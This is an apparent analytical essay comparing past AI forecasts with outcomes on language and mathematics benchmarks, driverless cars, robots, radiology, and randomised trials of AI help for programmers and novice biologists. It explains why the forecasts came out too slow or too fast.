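| Source of improvement | Points expected, July 2022 | Points credited, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A better way of choosing among answers than voting | 8, possibly 25 | 0 |
| More training on mathematical text | About 5 | −1 |
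| Better chain-of-thought methods | 3–5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| Training on an amount of text better suited to the model's size | 4, if anyone did it | 4 |
| A larger model | About 2, if anyone did it | 5 |
| More general training text | Not on the list | 2 |

The credited figures are rough, since OpenAI published little about how it trained GPT-4. The zero is also only technically correct, because it leaves out the better method that the contest disqualified. Steinhardt had expected only some of the listed changes to happen, but most of them did. He also hadn't considered that a new record-holder might be worse than the old one in some respect. GPT-4, for example, probably had less specialised mathematical training than the previous record-holder.

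Hypermind's forecasters also badly underestimated progress on MMLU, where GPT-4 reached 86.4% with an ordinary five-example prompt. Steinhardt attributed the gain mainly to scaling up, so a sudden combination of techniques doesn't explain the errors.

### Effort that follows the test

Early scores on a benchmark usually come from the few people who have tried it. The first MATH results came from a university group, which could not give GPT-3 extra mathematical training because OpenAI limited what outsiders could do with the model. Google then trained models of up to 540 billion parameters on 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text. Forecasters could not have predicted Google's effort from the early scores, just as they could not have predicted from the history of Go programs that DeepMind would take up the game.

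Once a benchmark becomes well known, companies have a reason to try to score well on it. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often reports its SWE-bench Verified score first when it announces a model, and that some people's job is to raise that score.

To quantify future effort, Steinhardt counted six leading language models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If releases arrive at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of a year with none is e^(−*r*), or 18% at this rate. For large projects aimed at mathematics he guessed 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. Since the two kinds of work probably rise and fall together, he settled on a 12% chance of no significant progress on MATH.

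The method assumes a constant release rate. If interest in language models had doubled the rate to 3.4 a year, the chance of a year without a release would have fallen to 3%.

Spending is even harder to predict from the past. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence reported in 2023 that both the experts and the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million. The newsletter's author expected one to pass $1 billion by 2025. One reader of the tournament's results pointed out that the experts started with much higher figures and lowered them after talking to the superforecasters.

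Forecasters can predict spending accurately and still underestimate AI progress. Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on the AI Futures Project's grading of *AI 2027*, says that Cotra's and Davidson's earlier models of AI progress came close on spending and the price of computing power but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress is the improvement in how much a given amount of computing can achieve.

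Effort also fails to explain the error in the SWE-bench Verified forecast. Respondents said that companies would train hard for that test, but they predicted faster progress than occurred. Effort does explain some other forecasts that were too fast, such as the one for Angry Birds, where the researchers expected a quick success and hardly anybody tried.

### Answers at a constant distance

Researchers in the surveys may have given a customary answer of about thirty years instead of estimating a date. Charles Platt observed that forecasts of transformative AI tend to put it about thirty years ahead whenever people make them, a pattern known as Platt's Law.

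Alexander used the repeated survey questions to test whether researchers had a fixed year in mind for a task or always gave the same waiting time. If they had a fixed year in mind and learned nothing new, they would have given the same year in 2022 as in 2016, whereas a constant waiting time would have moved the year six years later. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two. He thought that an answer such as "six years" might, in any year, mean only that a problem is hard but not impossible and that the speaker supports the people working on it.

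Forecasts based on how hard a task sounds can look accurate by luck. The 2016 and 2022 groups both put tasks that sounded moderately hard about five to ten years away. That worked reasonably well in 2016, but by 2022 some of those tasks were months away.

The three-year figure is hard to interpret, though, because a later date is sometimes the right response. The 2016 group had dated nine of the tasks in Alexander's table to 2022 or earlier, so anyone who thought one of these was still unsolved in 2022 had to name a later year. The median shift for these nine was five and a half years. For the 15 tasks that the 2016 group had dated to 2026, the median shift was only one year, so the expected wait fell from ten years in 2016 to about five in 2022.

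The answers better fit a slightly different habit, choosing from a short list of round numbers. In 2022, 22 of the 32 medians were exactly five or ten years away. Someone who thinks mostly in such steps can't easily answer "three months", which was right for the tasks ChatGPT was about to manage. The forecasters may still have thought about the question, since it asked for a number of years and people also round their real estimates.

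Habit can't explain why the 2022 group moved its forecasts for the Putnam competition 24 years earlier and for publishable theorems 29 years earlier. Those researchers had evidently noticed progress in AI mathematics, perhaps including Minerva, which came out that summer. Habit also wouldn't make forecasts consistently too slow. A five-year forecast was too slow for open-ended factual questions in 2022 but too fast for the 20-minute Atari task in 2016.

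### Narrow ranges and bets on no change

A forecaster with a sensible median can still be badly surprised if the range around it is too narrow. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) detected this problem before any results were in. He had asked readers of his website for 90% ranges on questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, such as what share of the participants in a programming contest the best system would beat. If the ranges were wide enough, nine in ten should contain the true answer. On the contest question, they were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer fell inside more than half of them. Carlini reports similar overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AI to transform the economy and among those who thought it would come to nothing.

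In the 2022 tournament, the experts and Steinhardt had nearly the same median forecast for the 2024 MATH score, at 80% and 80.7%. The experts' 95th percentile was 95%, and Steinhardt's was 97.5%. A year later, Metaculus gave a 7% chance that the score would exceed 97.5%, about half the chance it gave for exceeding 95%. Steinhardt attributed the difference between his forecast and the experts' to his practice at judging his own uncertainty.

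The contest's design probably made the problem worse. Hypermind limited the width of forecasts and displayed the current score beside the question. One participant suspected that seeing the score pulled less informed forecasters towards it.

Narrow forecast ranges make surprises more common, but they don't explain why median forecasts were too low. This happened on MATH and in the 2025 survey, where the median revenue forecast was about half the true figure.

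Forecasters who habitually bet on no change will expect too little progress on a new benchmark, which would produce low medians. Superforecasters earn their reputations on many kinds of question, and things often stay as they are. In the 2022 tournament, assuming no change beat most individual forecasters. The superforecasters' very low first-round forecast for MATH may be an example of this habit, although they also seem to have missed the news about Minerva.

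But some forecasts don't fit a habit of betting on no change. In 2021, Hypermind's forecasters expected the MATH score almost to double in a year and to pass 50% by 2025. A July 2021 study of Metaculus questions, summarised by Open Philanthropy, found weak signs that forecasters had overestimated progress. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected faster growth in time horizons than the experts did.

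### Which errors should fade

Forecasters can learn not to treat a few flat scores as a limit and to widen their ranges. If these mistakes were the main causes, errors should shrink on benchmarks with some history, and they have. For example, when Steinhardt made his 2022 forecast, MATH scores had risen by about 2.9 points a month since the benchmark came out, which would have taken them to 85% by June 2023. He saw that gains on earlier benchmarks had usually slowed after a large first jump, so he guessed that progress would continue at 60% of the old rate. That gave 71%, and the result was 69.6%. In the 2025 survey, people's ranges for benchmark scores were about the right width.

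New techniques and rising effort should keep causing errors, because past scores don't reflect them. The risk is greatest when there are few past scores, as there were for the expert panel's forecasts on LiveCodeBench Pro. Epoch AI suggests a similar reason for the errors about AI's effects on the world, for which forecasters had less good data than for benchmarks. Forecasters can allow for sudden jumps by giving more probability to high results, but they will still predict too little progress when several changes coincide and too much when companies lose interest.

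Constant-distance answers, which always place a milestone about the same number of years away, should also persist in surveys that ask a new sample of researchers about unfamiliar tasks each time. The predicted dates will tend to be too late when progress is speeding up and too early when it stalls. A tournament that scores the same people repeatedly should reduce the habit, since they find out when their usual waiting times are wrong.

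Knowing about past errors does not prevent new ones. Planned Obsolescence warned in 2023 that experts would probably be surprised again. In *Hurtling through 2026*, also published there, the author reviews the predictions she made that January. By early March, her forecast of the 50% time horizon for the whole year already seemed clearly too low. She also thought for a while that AI had disproved her prediction that it could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but when she checked, she found the case ambiguous. The surprisingly-early bias affects both cases, because she looked back before the year was over.

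## Driverless cars, robots and radiology, where progress was slower than predicted

Although forecasters often set their dates for language and mathematics tests too late, the best-known predictions for driverless cars, household robots and radiology were too early. Many of these were company promises, but there are also a few independent forecasts.

### Promises and forecasts about driverless cars

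In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in a ride-hailing service by 2021. A month later John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years. Early in 2019 Tesla's chief, Elon Musk, promised a million driverless taxis on the road by 2020.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, keeps a list of twenty such predictions by major executives from around 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reports that eighteen had come due by the end of 2025 and none had come true. These errors were probably not independent, since the companies were competing for the same investors and none wanted to look slow. Musk's promise also helped sell cars. Brooks says many Tesla buyers paid for software because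 they expected their car to earn money as a taxi.

Independent forecasts with dates are much scarcer. In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do a truck driver's job, and the median answer was a 50% chance within ten years. Unusually, asking for a date and asking for a probability gave the same result. The ten years ended in mid-2026.

Brooks published his own dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. Brooks (2022) recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that he was reacting to hype, including talk that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. He gave most of his dates as "no earlier than", including 2032 for a driverless taxi that could pick up and drop off people anywhere within a limited area of a major US city, and 2028 for driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities.

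### Where robotaxis stand in late 2026

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest US service. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that it operated in 14 cities in September. *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* (UA.News) reports 15 markets in early December and a rise in paid rides from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026. Growth in California is now slower. Using the state regulator's data, Hubbard (2026) calculates in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Over the quarter, 47.9% of its miles there had no rider aboard.

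In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks describes three groups of people who still help driverless cars operate: agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who instruct cars that cannot handle a situation on their own, and gig workers who do jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. In January 2026 he wrote that remote staff were thought to step in every few miles. The California data show 161,824 stops for remote help in the third quarter, or about one every 200 miles. The two figures may not be comparable, since remote staff might also advise a car without a recorded stop.

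Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents and returned at the end of July. On 11 November California barred Waymo from its freeways. Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* reports that three Waymo cars had driven into a construction zone and that another had tried to get past a police rolling blockade. Waymo then left freeways across the country. The company claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than an average human driver over 220 million miles, but this figure comes from its own analysis, which ends in March 2026.

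Tesla is harder to assess. It began a small service in Austin in June 2025 with safety staff in the cars, and removed them in January 2026, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*. But in August, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, was still unsure whether the cars were driving without supervision. Tesla had 42 cars on the Texas register of driverless vehicles in late May, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). By 17 November it had 1,507 and Waymo had 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). The register lists the cars a company may run, whether or not they are carrying riders. Tesla claims 10 million autonomous miles in total, against more than 200 million for Waymo, and Kothari, in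 *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether Tesla's figure includes supervised driving.

### How late the cars are

How late driverless taxis are depends on what counts as arrival. In October 2020, Waymo opened a service in the suburbs of Phoenix that sold the public rides with nobody at the wheel. If that counts, a 2016 forecast of driverless taxis by 2021 was right. If arrival means wide availability, and Brooks's 50 big cities are a fair threshold, the same forecast is already off by five years, with a ratio above 2.

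Musk missed his deadline under both definitions, because his promise was about Tesla's own cars. Even if Tesla's driverless service began in January 2026, it took about seven years instead of the just under two he had promised.

| Prediction | Kind | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2016: driverless ride-hailing cars by 2021 | Company promise | Ford has no such service | Too fast (ratio above 1.9) |
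| Lyft, 2016: most rides driverless within five years | Company promise | People still drive most of them | Too fast (ratio above 2) |
| Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis by 2020 | Company promise | 1,507 Teslas on the Texas register | Too fast (ratio above 4) |
| Researchers, 2016: even chance of automating truck driving by 2026 | Independent forecast | Waymo's much lighter cars are off the freeways | Probably too fast (ratio just above 1) |
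| Brooks, 2018: no taxi with free choice of stops before 2032 | Independent forecast | Waymo had one in San Francisco by the end of 2024 | Too slow (ratio at most 0.5) |
| Brooks, 2018: not in 50 big US cities before 2028 | Independent forecast | Waymo is in 15 markets | None yet |

Brooks would apply a stricter definition, under which a car that needs remote staff is not driverless. By that definition, nobody has yet kept even the most modest of the 2017 promises.

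### A sceptic's record

A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. Anyone can avoid errors by naming dates far enough away, so Brooks's many correct entries are weak evidence of skill. The entries that could plausibly have been wrong are better evidence.

The 2032 date is his clearest miss. By January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" what he had described, eight years ahead of his date. Instead of grading this as a plain error, he uses a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have happened but rely on people behind the scenes. This is partly fair, because companies had promised cars that needed no such help. But his prediction did not mention remote staff, and a passenger now gets nearly everything he described, so softening the miss this way makes his record look better than it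 should.

In mid-2026 Brooks also declared his 50-city prediction safe, because Waymo would have to grow from ten cities at the end of 2026 to fifty a year later. But Waymo had 14 by September, up from five at the end of 2025. It has roughly tripled in a year, and another tripling would take it to about 45. Brooks will probably still be right, especially after the freeway ban, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

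Other sceptics also declared victory too soon. In January 2024 the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described the sceptics as validated because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off San Francisco's streets. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, collapsed, but Waymo carried on, and its weekly rides have since grown about tenfold.

In other areas, even Brooks expected more progress than occurred. He thought a laboratory might demonstrate a robot delivering a parcel from van to front door in 2025, and one that could get around almost any US home in 2026. He has seen neither. He also thought electric cars might reach 30% of US sales in 2027, but their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. None of these predictions count as failures under his rules, but he concludes that his dates were slightly too early overall.

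He scores one of his predictions generously. He predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling it, although he explains in the same scorecard that they are deep neural networks.

### Laundry, LEGO and a street race

The 2016 survey included three tasks for robots: folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee, assembling any LEGO set from its instructions using general-purpose hardware, and, for a two-legged robot, beating the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets.

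| Task | Median from the date question | Chance within ten years, from the other wording | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 5.5 years (end of 2021) | 55% | Too fast (ratio about 1.9 and rising) |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 10 years (mid-2026) | 57.5% | Probably slightly too fast |
| Win a 5 km street race | 10 years (mid-2026) | 30% | Undecided |

Levermore judged all three unmet in February 2023. Nobody seems to have graded them since, so the later verdicts rest mostly on general evidence about robots. Brooks wrote at the start of 2026 that jointed robot hands had improved very slowly. The grasping in companies' own videos was usually a simple pinch, done very slowly, but a laundry robot has to match a shop worker's pace. The same weakness matters for LEGO, which requires precise handling of small parts. Several leaders of humanoid robot companies said in December 2025 that the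 machines were not yet useful products, according to the Wall Street Journal, which Brooks quotes.

The race is the task robots are most likely to have managed since 2023. Brooks acknowledges that two-legged robots can dance and somersault on hard, level surfaces they have practised on, and a road is closer to those surfaces than a cluttered bedroom is. He would object that the robots still can't cope with unfamiliar ground. He also has a commercial interest, because his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, though he has built humanoid robots for decades.

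The survey's two wordings again produced different answers for laundry. Researchers who gave dates put the chance of success within ten years at 90%, while those who gave probabilities put it at 55%.

The probability answers all came due in mid-2026, so they are free of the surprisingly-early bias. They add up to about 1.4 expected successes in three tasks. If robots managed none, the Brier score is 0.24, slightly better than always forecasting 50%. If robots managed only the race, the score is 0.37, because the researchers thought the race was the least likely of the three. If the tasks were independent, the researchers' probabilities imply about a 13% chance of no successes, so three tasks alone can't establish that the researchers were biased. Levermore's finding that robotics as a whole ran behind the forecasts somewhat strengthens the case for bias.

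### Radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people "should stop training radiologists now" because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years.

AI Forecast Ledger grades Hinton's prediction about radiology as missed, because the number of US radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. According to a 2025 projection, the supply will grow by another 25.7% by 2055, but the current shortage will continue.

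But his forecast was about skill, and employment numbers don't measure skill. A hospital could hire more radiologists even if a program read scans better than they did, for example because doctors were ordering more scans or the law required a doctor's signature. The period also starts two years before he spoke.

In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. By then, employment of radiologists had grown along with the use of AI. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared hundreds of AI tools for radiology, many of which do one narrow job, such as flagging a suspected bleed for a doctor to check.

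A fair test of the forecast would compare a program with radiologists on all the kinds of scans they read. If no program can yet match them on that test, the ratio is above 2. The forecast may have been about right for some individual kinds of scans.

### Why these forecasts were too fast

An AI system can set a record by solving half the problems on a mathematics test, but a car that can handle only half of all junctions is useless. A driverless car must also handle events so rare that its designers may never have seen them. An ordinary driver may meet a one-in-a-million-miles event once in a lifetime. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, so they would have met such an event about every three days.

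Driverless-car failures since late 2025 have mostly happened in unusual situations. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat dark signals as stop signs, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes requested confirmation from staff, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, so waiting cars blocked junctions. In Texas, Waymo suspended its San Antonio service for five months after cars got stuck on flooded roads. Rodney Brooks describes an empty Waymo that tried three times to squeeze past a truck outside his house while the driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet, until Brooks stood in the road to stop it.

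Mistakes are more serious on the road than in a test. Minerva could generate 64 answers to a mathematics problem and choose the most common one, but a car gets one attempt at each junction. One accident can also end a programme. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise was not entirely open about it. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024.

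Robots also have little data to learn from. Language models can learn from existing text and game programs from simulators, but nobody had a comparable store of records of what hands feel when they fold a shirt. Brooks argues that companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing, because their training ignores forces and weight. He thinks better hands will need new mechanical designs as well as more training. He points to suction grippers, which have become much better at picking objects out of jumbled piles, partly because a soft cup adapts to an object's shape without sophisticated control. Many robotics companies are betting instead that enough data will solve the problem.

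Regulation slowed some launches. Waymo had hoped to open in London by September 2026, but it lacked a permit and now expects to start in 2027. Tesla has no permit to carry passengers in driverless cars in California, so people drive its taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area. But regulation can't be the main reason for Tesla's delay, because the company operated in Texas and still had only 42 vehicles on that state's register in May 2026. California's freeway ban was also a response to what the cars had done.

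Lack of interest helps to explain the late result on Angry Birds, but it does not explain the slow progress on driverless cars. Waymo alone raised $5.6 billion for its expansion in 2025.

### Ability or adoption

The survey's instructions to researchers included "think feasibility, not adoption", but executives' promises usually combined the two. Lyft's forecast depended on both cars that could drive themselves and enough of them to replace most of its drivers. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that people make very wrong predictions by switching between the different speeds at which technologies develop and spread. He thinks a new research idea takes ten to twenty years just to reach a solid laboratory demonstration.

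Forecasters overestimated how soon household robots would have the necessary skills, which laboratories have not yet demonstrated. Their error about driverless cars was also mostly about ability. By 2020, Waymo's cars could drive without anyone at the wheel in one group of suburbs, but making them reliable in busier places was slow. Ridership then grew from 50,000 to 500,000 rides a week in about two years, doubling roughly every seven months. If the public or regulators had been the main obstacle, it would probably not have grown so fast.

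Radiology is the one case where the available evidence can't separate the two, because the figures that people quote are about jobs.

Recent promises, like earlier ones, depend on both what the machines can do and how widely people adopt them. Brooks cites the head of a robotics company who expects 10% of US households to have a humanoid robot by 2030. That would require a robot that can work in an ordinary cluttered home, which Brooks says no laboratory has demonstrated, and then about 13 million deliveries in roughly four years.

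## Whether an early benchmark result means real ability was underestimated

The dispute over whether driverless cars have arrived is mostly about what counts as driverless. A benchmark score looks more definite, and people often treat an early one as proof that forecasters underestimated AI. When Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH against a forecast of 12.7%, the obvious conclusion was that AI had become good at mathematics sooner than forecasters expected. That conclusion depends on three premises:

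1. The score beat the forecast.
2. The score measures the ability that gives the benchmark its name.
3. The forecasters were predicting that ability.

### Did the score beat the forecast?

Forecasting contests usually ask for the best published score, which depends on who ran which tests. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1 and the result was 1.13, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro achieved on only five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested, which would have put the forecast further below the result. Epoch AI first recorded the year's best OSWorld score as 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6%. The forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled its error.

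These details can change how we judge a close forecast, but they make little difference to errors as large as those on MATH, MMLU or LiveCodeBench Pro.

### Faulty questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is supposed to measure programming ability with 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code. Automated tests that the model can't see then check whether the change works.

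The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark were responsible. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the set. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix, such as using a function name that the description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

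OpenAI's audit implies that at least 16% of the 500 problems, or about 82, are faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score about 84%. AI Digest's respondents had forecast 88% for the end of 2025, which looked too high when the best score was 80.9%. Much of that error now seems to come from flaws in the benchmark rather than from misjudging models' programming ability. Epoch AI had doubted that faulty questions were holding scores near 80%, because earlier checks put the error rate at 5–10%.

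Some of the answers had also leaked, because the projects are public and models can learn from the original fixes during training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question a version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned an option it recalled from the project's later release notes.

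The 80.9% score could understate programming ability because of faulty tests, or overstate it because of leaked answers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken problems. Some of those problems have tests that an incomplete fix can pass.

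Companies also tune their models to well-known tests, which can raise scores faster than it improves the general skill. Rewording the questions is one way to check for this. Every model tested scored lower on paraphrased WinoGrande questions than on the originals, although memorisation seemed to explain little of the drop.

Defects like these can explain an error of a few points, but probably not the error on MATH. Minerva's score would fall to the forecast only if about three-quarters of its correct answers were discounted as coming from leaked or faulty questions.

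### New problems

The strongest reply to worries about leaked answers is AI performance on problems that no model could have seen. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems every year, and in 2025 AI systems solved five of them, enough for a gold medal. All three premises hold here. Gold came years before most forecasters expected, the contest tests whether contestants can write correct proofs for hard problems, and the forecasting questions were about the gold medal itself.

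FrontierMath, whose problems are mostly unpublished, gives similar evidence. The best score passed Todd's end-of-2026 forecast a year early. Some doubt remains even with unpublished problems, because o3 scored lower when Epoch AI ran the benchmark than in OpenAI's own tests.

Unsolved research problems have no published solutions for a model to copy, so leaked answers couldn't explain OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations if mathematicians confirm it. A single proof would still be weak evidence about the rest of a mathematician's work, such as deciding which questions are worth asking.

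In mathematics, the early results seem to show that forecasters underestimated a real ability to solve precisely stated problems whose answers others can check.

### What the forecasters were predicting

To predict a benchmark score, a forecaster has to guess how capable AI will become, along with other things such as whether companies will publish high scores and how hard they will work on the test. Wrong guesses about these other things partly explain the low forecasts for Cybench and MATH.

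Forecasters can also agree about scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who once expected human-level AI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. A crucial difference is how far they trust benchmarks as a guide to general ability, so a score reached earlier than expected gives someone with Erdil's view little reason to change his mind. The Winograd schemas' designers were likewise mistaken mainly about what their test measured.

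Many people who read about benchmarks want to know how much AI can help someone do a job. Two randomised trials have measured this directly, and people forecast both results beforehand.

### Experienced programmers were slower with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers who regularly worked on large, public software projects and had an average of five years' experience on them. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each one. When it was, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

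The researchers measured the effect as a percentage change:

Change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

They adjusted this for how long the developers had expected each task to take, because the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder.

| Source | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| The 16 developers, before starting | −24% |
| 34 economics experts | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
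| The 16 developers, looking back | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, while the machine learning experts had expected 62. The experts knew the study's design and could earn a small payment for accuracy. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest (the correlation between forecast and actual time was about 0.6), but they were wrong about how AI would affect those times, even after months of using it.

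These forecasts were too fast because they overestimated how useful AI was. In the same year, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel set its forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro far too low. Different people made the two sets of forecasts, but in 2025 experts overestimated how much AI helped programmers and underestimated its scores on programming tests.

With only 16 developers, the trial is stronger evidence that the forecasts were wrong than that there was a slowdown. The 95% range for the effect runs from 2% to 39% more time. That barely excludes no effect, but even a 2% increase is far from the forecast 24% saving.

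The researchers examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI. They already knew their projects well, so AI had less to add. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and depended on conventions that nobody had written down. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work.

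Preliminary tests by the same team help explain how this fits with high benchmark scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a fix for these projects, but it usually left out documentation, tests or formatting the projects required. A fix can get full marks on a benchmark that runs only its own tests, even if the project's maintainers would reject it.

### The follow-up

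Becker and colleagues warned that later models might well speed up the same developers. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that with AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (range 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include the possibility of no effect.

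METR considers these results very weak evidence because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than it measured.

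If the 18% saving is roughly right, the developers' original forecast of 24% was about a year too early. The experts' forecasts of nearly 40% would still be too high, though they could be right for the developers who declined to take part in the follow-up.

Some estimates for 2026 are far higher. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that AI had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. Other METR staff disagree. The inference depends on each line of code being as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful because developers in the 2025 trial wrote 47% more code per expected hour of work when they could use AI, and still took longer.

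### Novices in a biology laboratory

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Most predicted it would happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched that team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

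*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help beginners do the work, as high scores on such questions seemed to suggest. The study had 153 participants with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, half had only the internet and half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference.

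This trial also had forecasts, which Parry, Williams and colleagues collected from 77 people before the results came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI | Expected gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
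| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The median forecaster expected about 21 of the 77 people with AI to succeed, but only 4 did. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from both results, mostly because they overestimated beginners in general. Their medians imply a smaller gain from AI than the whole group's medians do. There were only 17 virologists, so the comparison between groups is rough.

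The trial is much weaker evidence that AI gave no help at all. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The range for the main result runs from a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate, which includes the 2.25 times implied by the median forecasts. The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, but its range also included no effect.

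Forecasters made the first error, about the virology questions, before o3's result was known. The second survey came after August 2025, when the high score was public, so some respondents may have overcorrected by treating a score on written questions as a measure of how much AI would help a beginner, though the surveys can't show this.

The gap between the two results has several explanations. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. In a METR (2026) post, one of the trial's organisers adds that trials may underestimate AI because many participants were slow to learn how to use it. For example, 40% of those with AI never sent it a picture. But people who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

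*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so poor use was only part of the problem. It also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. After seeing the trial's results, the forecasters had lowered their expectations, and their median forecast was that 7% of people with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat. Better advice could make that forecast too low, but nobody appears to have published a repeat.

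Trained scientists seem to face a similar limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Google and Google DeepMind build or sell AI, so they had little reason to play down its benefits. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks, partly because earlier benchmarks relied on tidy charts and images from published papers and might miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

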